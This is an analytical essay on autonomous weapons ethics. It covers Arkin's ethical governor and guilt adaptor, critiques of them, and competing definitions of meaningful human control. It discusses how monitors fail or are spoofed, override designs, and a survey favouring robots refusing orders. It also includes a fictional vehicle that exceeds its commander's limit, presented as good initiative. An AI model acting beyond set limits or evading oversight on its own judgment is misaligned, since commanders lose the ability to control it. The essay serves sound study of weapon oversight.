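In the simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter patrols two areas with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian harm. Ground forces then discover two dead noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged civilian building. Each forecast was too low by one step on the damage scale, and the mission is of medium necessity:

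Guilt = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each class of weapon is disabled when the score reaches a set threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. A score of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with Hellfires and again kills more noncombatants than predicted, which raises the score to its maximum of 100 and disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

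The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the failed forecasts for the other 56.25. Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose the weights arbitrarily, and other weights could make the deaths count for more. But with any weights, the adaptor would still depend on somebody finding the bodies. If the ground forces had not been nearby, the damaged building alone would have produced 18.75 points.

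The adaptor also does not fix the original fault, so for the second attack the helicopter relied on the same damage estimator that had just failed. The design included a review that could add new prohibitions after a mission, but the team had not built it. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. That seems right, although in their simulation the helicopter stopped only after two harmful attacks.

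### Accepting responsibility and overruling the governor

The responsibility advisor starts running before launch. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission from a library that a commander has approved. The screen explains each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation separately. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

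During the mission, one person can overrule the governor to stop an attack immediately. Overruling it to order an attack it has blocked takes two people with separate authorisation, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system notifies military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, because the system could then "only err on the side of not firing".

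Their paper implements the override as an "exclusive or", so switching it on reverses the governor's current setting. Taken literally, this is dangerous because the governor continually re-evaluates the rules. It might withdraw permission to fire just as an operator presses the override to stop an attack, and the override would then restore permission. Separate controls for stopping and firing avoid the problem. Arkin described the stop control to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button".

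The team tested the advisor by having an experimenter log in as an inexperienced user. The advisor displayed the right rules for the cemetery mission and for one based on footage of an Apache helicopter pilot being told to kill a wounded man. This showed that the screens worked, but the team still had to find out whether people who see such warnings obey the law more often.

In Arkin's opinion survey, the other half of the Army project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an unethical order. Arkin infers that ethical behaviour may matter more to them than keeping the robot under human control. The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

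### One convoy, from briefing to damage report

The team demonstrated the components separately, but another of the governor's scenarios shows how they would work together. A drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

Before launch, the operator accepted the obligation to attack convoys in this area. The perception software's identification meets the required confidence level, the conditions for the obligation are met, and no prohibition applies. The governor therefore searches for a permissible way to attack, starting with the bomb. It rejects one release point because the bomb would damage the hospital, which the law forbids. It rejects others because the target is not important enough to justify the damage to the flats. It then finds a point that spares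 both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the attack goes ahead. An operator who knew that the taxi was full could have stopped the attack, given a working link and enough time.

The demonstration ended there. Suppose the software had predicted one death and troops later counted three. On a mission of medium necessity, this underestimate of one step would raise the guilt score by 0.75 × (3 + 50) = 39.75. If no troops reached the site and the drone's camera could not see inside the wreck, the score would stay at zero and the drone would keep all its weapons.

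### Would robots break the law less often than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives. He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them whatever roboticists think.

Arkin also argues that soldiers often fall short of ethical standards. He relies on a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half in each service (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) said that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had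 injured or killed an innocent person.

These figures are disturbing, but they only loosely support the conclusion. They concern the conduct of troops who meet civilians face to face, and a radar-seeking munition does not replace those troops. A fair comparison would need the rate of unlawful or mistaken strikes by crews who do the same job as the robot, which the survey doesn't include.

Arkin then argues that many violations have causes that don't affect machines. In the survey, angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. A robot has no anger and no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is certain, even at the risk of being destroyed. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin believes this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian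 airliner in 1988.

This is the most persuasive part of Arkin's case, though a remotely piloted drone also keeps its crew out of danger and still leaves the choice of target to a person. Arkin replies that abuses occur even when a human operator is directly in charge. Software, like people, can be biased towards what it has seen most often, so a classifier trained mostly on military vehicles may label an unclear image of a lorry as a military vehicle. Feelings also sometimes restrain people. Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, points out that soldiers may resist a dictator's order to attack their own people, and robots would not.

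Arkin also expects robots to see more than soldiers and to combine information from more sources before firing. His argument depends mostly on this premise, which is a forecast. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Lastly, he argues that robots serving beside soldiers could report violations and that their presence might deter some. That may be true, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

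### A check that trusts what it checks

Suppose the perception software labels a school bus a troop carrier with high certainty. The system then treats the statement "TargetDiscriminated" as true. No prohibition applies, because the evidence contains no sign of children, and the governor lets the attack proceed. The adaptor then compares the predicted number of civilian deaths, zero, with the observed number. If the same software counts the dead as soldiers, the observed number is also zero. Both checks miss the same error, which is the common-cause failure described earlier.

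Sharkey makes this objection when he calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems nobody has yet developed. He goes too far when he adds that it has no inference engine, since the prototype included a simple one to evaluate the rules. But even with sound inference, the governor would still allow an attack on the bus if another system had mislabeled it.

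Arkin and colleagues concede most of this. They say that their research assumes accurate identification, and that this is beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect machines to eventually identify targets better than people, through faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points. Their design contains partial remedies. The certainty threshold helps if the software's confidence is well calibrated, and a closer look helps if a poor view caused the mistake. Intelligence from elsewhere could help more, because a report that the bus left a school this morning doesn't depend on the drone's camera.

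Sharkey has a related complaint about proportionality. He separates the "easy" problem of choosing a weapon and an aim that reduce the harm from the "hard" problem of deciding whether to attack at all. In his example, software might cut the deaths at a school of 200 children to 50 by selecting a different bomb, but that would not settle whether anyone should have bombed near the school. Arkin's search over weapons deals with the easy problem and leaves the hard one to whoever fills in the table.

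### Guilt, compassion and other borrowed words

Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary. He argues that guilt requires awareness of one's responsibilities, and the adaptor has only a number that rises until the weapons switch off. He suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He calls words such as "guilt" and "humane" "linguistic Trojan horses", because a politician who accepts them may then assume that the machine has the rest of a human conscience.

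Arkin and colleagues had already explained in a footnote that "guilt" refers to a variable and that the robot feels nothing, which answers the charge for anyone who reads the note. Elsewhere, however, they contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", because the law already contains compassion for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey replies that one might as well call his refrigerator compassionate because it has never kept his children from their food. Arkin did not abandon the idea, and in *Moral Emotions for Robots* he hopes to model compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that look after children and the elderly.

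Sharkey quotes a 2012 report in which a Pentagon advisory board discussed Arkin's work and warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from writing appropriate rules of engagement.

### Five arguments against an artificial conscience

Noto La Diega, a legal scholar who wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, calls the artificial conscience a marketing ruse to make such weapons acceptable. The modest grant and the Army's lukewarm interest don't suggest much of a marketing campaign, but the phrase "ethical robot" could reassure the public whatever its author intended. Noto La Diega's five arguments don't depend on anyone's motives.

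He begins with the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's separation of law and ethics. Conduct can be lawful but immoral, or the reverse, and a machine that follows one society's morals may violate another's. This argument mostly doesn't apply to Arkin's governor, whose permanent prohibitions come from the laws of war and not from a moral theory, so "legal governor" would have been a better name for it.

Noto La Diega also considers built-in ethics paternalistic, because it steers people towards options that designers chose and gives them less practice at taking responsibility. The responsibility advisor is meant to prevent this, but it is doubtful that ticking boxes before a mission makes anyone exercise judgement.

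His complaint about technocracy is harder to answer. Unlike legislators, programmers choose values out of public view, and voters can't remove them. Although governments negotiated the rule against attacking hospitals, no one negotiated the table of acceptable collateral damage or the weight of 1 assigned to a dead noncombatant.

A machine with many moral instructions may also be unreliable, because the instructions may conflict and cause it to fail at its main task. When the governor's rules conflict, prohibitions always take priority over obligations, so the robot holds fire. An enemy who learns this can park beside a hospital to avoid attack, and commanders may then be tempted to use the override.

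Noto La Diega argues that ethics is intrinsically human because it rests on feeling and desire. If so, no robot can be moral. Arkin's main claim could still be true, because a machine without morals might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier.

### A weapon that only recognises what it must not hit

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed a narrow safeguard they call minimally just AI. The software would withhold an attack only when it recognised a protected person or symbol, such as somebody surrendering or a red cross on a roof. It would not decide whether an attack is lawful or proportionate.

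Arkin's governor keeps the weapon from firing unless every test succeeds, whereas the minimal version lets an attack continue unless it recognises something protected. If a person has already chosen the target and the software misses a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary weapon. If the software detects a red cross that isn't there, a lawful target survives. So the addition should not make civilians worse off, unless commanders come to rely on it and take more risks.

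It also requires far less perceptual ability, because a standard emblem is easier to recognise than a civilian. But most civilians carry no emblem, so the school bus from the earlier example would get no protection, and recognising surrender would be no easier. An enemy could also break the law by painting red crosses on its tanks, and a weapon that always obeyed the symbol would spare them.

### After the prototypes

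Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department, and that he did not know whether the department would ever use his design. No armed force has publicly reported fielding the governor, the adaptor or the advisor. Later projects have continued the research in simulation, including one at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, that has tested "ethical control" on missions for unmanned vessels. The school hopes to give commanders enough confidence to authorise such systems to use lethal or life-saving force.

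Arkin has since moved from building restraint into weapons to grading them before use. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets a legal minimum defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters record anything beyond the law, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm. The example mission is the 2009 convoy, with the same hospital, block of flats and taxi. The scheme is still under development.

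## What meaningful human control requires

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in the 2011 doctrine note described earlier, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the treaty article on legal review, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

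The organisation expected that people would always set some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, but thought this alone was "clearly not sufficient human control". It also asked that the people planning an attack have adequate information about the area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and later effects, and why any particular object has come up as a target. It said that an operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

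The words "individual attacks" matter because Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several objects. In its view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects. But the phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread without those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people could then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

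Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for delegates in Geneva, gave an example of control that isn't meaningful. A person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but doesn't decide whether to fire. The memo also raised the question of how far computer programming can count as "human" control.

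Article 36's example of existing practice was the sensor-fused shell, such as the German SMArt 155. A commander chooses an area, and the shell searches it for something like the heat of a vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. The commander's control depends on the size of the area and the length of the search. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. Article 36 worried that claims about better sensors and programming would lead states to accept wider areas and longer searches. A claim that a weapon can check itself could easily be used to justify the same changes.

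### A munition out of contact

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. A commander releases a loitering munition to hunt armoured vehicles in a square ten kilometres on each side, for up to two hours. Recent drone footage shows enemy armour there and no civilians. The munition stays inside the square and holds fire if its confidence in an identification is below a set limit. Twenty minutes after launch, the enemy jams the link, and the commander can no longer view the munition's sensor feed or call it off. An hour later, buses carrying evacuees enter the square.

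A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the square in twelve minutes, so the commander's information about the roads goes out of date well before the search ends. By Article 36's standard, the launch was a positive action for which the commander can be held accountable, but the commander lacks adequate information about whatever the munition eventually strikes. In its papers, Article 36 treats limits set in advance as insufficient, however well the weapon keeps to them, so a machine's own checks can at most support human control.

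### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that, like the Phalanx, can fire without a person approving each shot. Some missiles can't be recalled after launch. Horowitz and Scharre consider people to be in control in all these cases, and they identify three components:

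1. Operators make informed and conscious decisions to use the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that people can control its use effectively.

These components place demands on both the person and the machine. They set no maximum area or duration, as long as the operator knows the setting well enough to judge whether an attack would be lawful. They also don't require a way to abort the attack.

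Whether the launch passes therefore depends on what the commander knew beforehand, not on the loss of contact alone. It could pass if the commander had good reason to think the roads would stay empty for two hours. If an evacuation was likely and the enemy was known to jam links, the commander did not know enough to launch. On this account, a monitor can be part of a well-designed weapon, but it cannot replace the operator's decision or the information behind it.

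Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether meaningful human control is only a way to ensure that people obey existing law or a separate rule that could prohibit an otherwise lawful weapon. They also don't settle whether someone must control each attack or whether a senior officer exercises enough control by writing the rules of engagement.

### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, answer the second question. Heather Roff is a political scientist, and Richard Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They divide control into three periods. Before a conflict, designers, buyers and trainers make the weapon controllable. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, institutions hold people to account.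 Their conditions are:

- **Person:** The user has accurate information about the purpose, the technology and the context, starts the weapon while that information is still relevant, and answers for the result.
- **Machine:** The weapon is predictable and reliable, can show users the goals and reasoning behind its actions, and is designed so that a malfunction does not become a catastrophe.
- **Setting:** The place is simple enough, and the area and time small enough, for the commander to predict the outcome.

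There must also be a capacity for timely intervention.

Roff and Moyes argue that meaningful human control has to exist at the tactical level, where somebody applies the law to a particular attack. Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that people must judge each attack separately. In their view, an order from a distant headquarters is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

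The law doesn't specify how far apart two strikes can be, in space or time, and still belong to one attack. If armies used "attack" to cover everything a weapon did in an afternoon, they could claim to control every attack while deciding less and less. A single loitering munition strikes only once, so it can't move from one attack to another. But a dozen released together could strike in a dozen places, and the commander might call that one attack.

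Even with one munition, the commander's information is no longer accurate once the buses arrive. The commander can't intervene either, but Roff and Moyes allow intervention "by either another system, process, or human", on timescales as short as picoseconds. Under their account, a machine's checks can therefore help stop an attack, although a person must still judge the attack and order it.

### Tracking and tracing

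*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may recognise a strong reason to act and still be unable to do so, while a brainwashed person may act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

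The first is *tracking*. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. Part of this condition comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "there are children at the target". A detection method tracks P if:

- were P false, the method would not report P
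- were P true, the method would report P

A good test score does not prove that a system meets these conditions. In one well-known example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system must also respond to the facts it detects in the way the relevant people would have reason to respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must decide how reliable a system has to be.

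The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for crashes even though they may have been unable to drive safely at the time, because they could have decided not to drink.

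The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think that its use is the army's responsibility, while the officers accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

The tracing condition applies to the person and the tracking condition to the machine. The account sets no fixed limit on where a weapon may operate, but a simpler setting can make tracking easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists, and a military could confine a weapon to the open sea. Neither condition requires a person to be close to the attack in space or time. An attack can be under human control and still be wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime.

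The munition's commander can satisfy the tracing condition by understanding the weapon and accepting responsibility for it. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy. If the software would confidently label a bus an armoured vehicle, it fails to track the facts. If a ceasefire begins ninety minutes after launch, the commander has a decisive reason not to attack, but the munition cannot receive that information. It could respond to the possibility of a ceasefire only if somebody had programmed it to stop when it lost contact.

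On this account, a weapon is under control only if it responds to the right reasons, so the machine's own checks play a large role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of 2018 could not respond to those reasons in unstructured surroundings without supervision, but thought future robots might.

### Three roles for people

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to derive the requirements for human control from the reasons for wanting it. In their view, human control must act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. It must also preserve the conditions for holding someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including enemy soldiers.

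They doubt that one formula can secure all three for every weapon, so they propose graded rules. They adapt their five levels from a scale by Sharkey, who criticized Arkin's governor.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
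| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Strikes planned in advance; attacks on people or occupied objects in structured places without civilians |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | Purely defensive systems, such as Iron Dome |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | No exception proposed |

L1 and L2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule that sets the minimum level of human control for a particular mission, place and way the weapon works. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so each is a reason for L1 or L2.

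The person also needs training that counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The machine must explain why it proposes an attack and present its data in a form people can understand.

This approach gives the clearest answer about the munition. A person must choose the target because the munition loiters and looks for targets that nobody has identified in advance, and civilians may enter the area. When the link fails, the munition is operating at L5, so the commander may release it only if it cannot attack without the link. This restriction protects the people on the buses, but it also lets the enemy protect its tanks by jamming the link.

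Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning, a more permissive "wider loop" approach that they attribute to the Dutch government. They think such control may be enough for known, fixed targets but not for a loitering weapon, since the conditions that justified the launch may change during the search. In their scheme, a machine's checks may help the person decide, but they do not by themselves reduce the level of human control required. States could conceivably agree on an exception for weapons with very good monitors, though Amoroso and Tamburrini do not suggest one.

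### American and Geneva wording

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control. A commander can finish exercising judgement before launching the munition, but control suggests some influence over what happens next. The American phrase also refers to the use of force in general, not to each attack, and does not define "appropriate". Horowitz and Scharre list the policy's more specific requirements, such as realistic testing, time limits and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A supporter of the launch could point to the munition's two-hour limit, while an opponent could point out that it can no longer be switched off.

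*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Geneva talks have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On its own, this wording does not specify what people must control or set a minimum that applies in every context. One government could read it as requiring a live link over a populated area, and another as allowing a commander to rely on limits set before launch. Neither this phrase nor "meaningful human control" by itself indicates whether a machine's own checks count.

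### Is the phrase empty or too demanding?

Critics can fairly question how clear the term "meaningful human control" is. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only appears to solve the problem. Ten years later, *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still found no universally accepted definition.

Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" stands for a question governments have yet to settle. They add that telling armies to obey the law is not a precise alternative, since armies can reinterpret terms such as "attack". The law of war already relies on vague words, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality.

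The rival definitions also have much in common, so the phrase "meaningful human control" has some shared meaning. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combines them into five elements: awareness, the choice and preparation of the weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. But Horowitz and Scharre's definition might allow the munition's launch, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's would forbid it unless the weapon could not attack without a link. The commander therefore could not work out what to do from a treaty that contained only the phrase.

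Another objection is that the phrase requires more control than soldiers have ever had. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answer that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a rock after it is thrown.

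This is a good argument against that standard, but not against the others. Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information, which Horowitz and Scharre endorse. The comparison with a rock is also imperfect. A rock is in the air for a few seconds and flies towards something the thrower chose, whereas the munition may choose its own target nearly two hours after launch. A landmine is a closer precedent, and states have restricted mines.

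### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the word "control" is the problem. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. In war, they argue, such control requires a link that the enemy can attack, and it slows machines that armies buy partly for their speed. They propose "meaningful human command" instead.

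Hepworth and colleagues base their model on mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and has been adopted by many Western armies. A commander states the mission's purpose, the desired result, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The commander must express an intent that the machine can process and must understand what the machine can do. The machine must have been tested and certified for the mission, which may take it to places without communications, and must report back when it can.

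They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it differently. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", bounded instructions for what a system may do in different situations. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they later become unable to decide.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision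 as the kind of initiative expected from a good human subordinate.

Command depends heavily on a machine's own checks, because the machine must detect when it is reaching the limits of its orders. In the story, it also decides to exceed one of those limits. This is reasonable for an evacuation, since the soldier might die while the vehicle waits. For the munition, acting is the greater risk. If it waits, a tank may escape, but if it relaxes its confidence limit to fulfil the commander's wish to destroy the enemy's armour, it may hit a bus. A commander of weapons would need some limits that the weapon can never relax. Devitt's directives seem better suited to setting them, since an instruction written before launch could require the munition to stop attacking after ten minutes without contact.

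The criticism of control also applies to only some versions of it. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a long gap between a person's decision and its effect, so neither account needs a constant link. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules do need one for the munition, which is a real military disadvantage. Roff and Moyes would object that a broad statement of intent is not a legal judgement about each attack. A human subordinate who receives such an order can make that judgement and be punished for getting it wrong. Hepworth and colleagues themselves concede that the mutual trust that mission command relies on does not carry over to machines, and they settle for a commander's confidence in how the machine will perform.

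They also argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Such a chain does always exist, but that doesn't show that anyone in it satisfies the tracing condition. In the munition's case, at least one person would have to understand what it might do eighty minutes after launch, when the buses arrive and it can't request instructions, and accept the blame for what it does.

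## Can a machine's restraint count as human control?

A munition that holds fire because a bus has driven into its search area has done what its commander would have wanted. Supporters of self-monitoring weapons draw different conclusions from this. According to the *extension argument*, the commander was in control all along, because the munition was carrying out limits the commander had set. This argument still requires a person whose wishes the weapon carries out. According to the *substitution argument*, the commander's control matters less, because the more reliably a weapon restrains itself, the less supervision it needs.

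### Limits written in advance

The extension argument has three premises:

1. People can set adequate limits on an attack before it starts.
2. The weapon will enforce those limits when nobody can intervene.
3. A weapon that enforces a person's limits is carrying out that person's control.

Devitt, the philosopher who proposed advance control directives, describes what the first premise would require in practice. A directive would describe the weapon and its weak points, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may perform, the legal rules, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would make the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander for the behaviour he or she authorised. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and decision scientists. They would slow down very fast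 operations and speed up very slow ones until a person could follow each decision. Once out of contact, the weapon would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and take the action the directive specifies. Devitt argues only that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

The medical directives that inspired the idea have a discouraging record, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped some people, including patients with dementia, but much evidence shows no link between having a directive and the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and no prior conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt thinks armies should take this evidence seriously, though she adds that designers can restrict what a machine does and that a machine can't change its mind about the agreement.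 But the weapon would then also keep to an agreement that its commander now wanted to cancel.

Proportionality is the hardest thing to settle beforehand. Suppose a directive signed at dawn lets a munition strike ammunition lorries even if two civilians may die, because commanders expect the enemy to attack at noon. At ten o'clock the enemy calls off the attack. The munition's sensors still detect the same lorries and civilians, but the military advantage that justified the risk has shrunk. Asaro (2012) makes a deeper objection in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, arguing that lives and military objectives have no fixed values that a commander could enter in advance, because people partly set those values by weighing them.

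The commander can avoid this problem by permitting no civilian harm and having the directive expire after a short time. A change in the enemy's plans then can't make an acceptable number of deaths unacceptable. This is a good reply, though it has the same drawbacks as Sari's weapon that disengages at any sign of risk to civilians. The first premise is therefore fairly secure for limits that rule out attacks, but weak for limits that state how much harm is acceptable.

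### Who checks the monitor?

The second premise requires the weapon to detect when it has reached a limit. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy lorry. The sensor might report the same confidence for cardboard wheels that the enemy built to fool it, so the commander needs some way to tell when the reported confidence is untrustworthy.

A second monitor could check the first, but it could also be wrong, and so could a third. Devitt notes that this difficulty has been compared to the frame problem, the puzzle in cognitive science of how a mind or machine can tell which facts are relevant. The frame problem may have no computable solution.

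Extra monitors help up to a point. Suppose a condition such as fog defeats every monitor in 5% of wrong identifications, and each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. With n monitors, the share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ. That is 14.5% with one monitor, 6.0% with two and 5.1% with three, and no number of monitors will bring it below 5%.

People end similar regresses all the time. Auditors check a company's accounts and a regulator inspects the auditors, but the chain of inspectors stops somewhere. For a weapon, the chain can end in a device simple enough for people to examine completely, such as a clock that disarms the warhead after twenty minutes. For limits that a clock can't enforce, such as those that require recognising a bus, someone has to end the chain by deciding how many mistakes to tolerate. The regress doesn't refute the extension argument, but it does mean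 that a commander who claims to be in control needs to know roughly how often the monitor fails, not just that there is one on board.

Enemies complicate the second premise further. They can protect a target by making a weapon hold fire, as with the red crosses painted on tanks in an earlier example. If they learn what its checks overlook, they may also be able to turn it towards something its commander never meant to hit, which can kill bystanders. In both cases the enemy has gained some control over when the weapon fires.

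People also fall for tricks, so this isn't a decisive objection. But a crew that notices a deception can adapt during the mission, and a different crew might never have fallen for it. A thousand munitions with the same software, however, will all make the same mistake until somebody updates them. Devitt recommends combining independent sources of evidence, as some self-driving cars do with lidar, radar and cameras, but warns that a creative enemy could plant false signs in several sources at once.

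The side using the weapon may also loosen its limits. Devitt expects directives to vary with each commander's attitude to risk and to be more aggressive for some missions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, discuss Lavender, software that Israel has used in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants. Relying on press reporting, they conclude that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. A unit losing soldiers every day will be tempted to accept lower levels.

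If commanders can relax a weapon's limits whenever they like, the restraint is under human control but gives civilians little assurance. If nobody can relax them, civilians have more assurance, but the commander has less control and the weapon may fail to carry out a lawful order. Designers can reduce this conflict by letting any one person tighten a limit at once and requiring a second person, a delay and a permanent record to loosen it. Arkin's rule that two people must agree to override the weapon's block on an attack follows this pattern, though two people in the same unit may be under the same pressure.

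### Whose decision is it?

Asaro's account of delegation challenges the third premise. A commander can delegate authority to a person who can bear responsibility for using it, and must then oversee that person's conduct. Since a weapon can't bear responsibility, Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate to it the decision to kill.

A defender of the extension argument can answer that the commander has delegated nothing. On this view, a soldier who sets a safety catch doesn't share responsibility with it, and a weapon that stops at a boundary is just a more elaborate safety catch. This answer works well for a boundary or a time limit, but less well for an instruction such as "spare ambulances", because the software has to decide whether vehicles the commander will never see are ambulances.

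Armies use briefings to check how subordinates understand an order. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefings, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. A commander might learn from these that a lieutenant wouldn't treat an unmarked van full of wounded people as an ambulance. The nearest equivalent for a weapon in Devitt's scheme is a simulation that tests whether it has properly understood its orders. The simulation can reveal a misunderstanding only if somebody thought to include a case where it would show up.

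Another question is how far removed from the attack the human decision may be. The loosest reading of human control described in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) includes an engineer who codes part of the targeting software and leaves the weapon to make individual decisions in battle. Holland Michel rejects that reading and wants the user to be present, conscious and undistracted.

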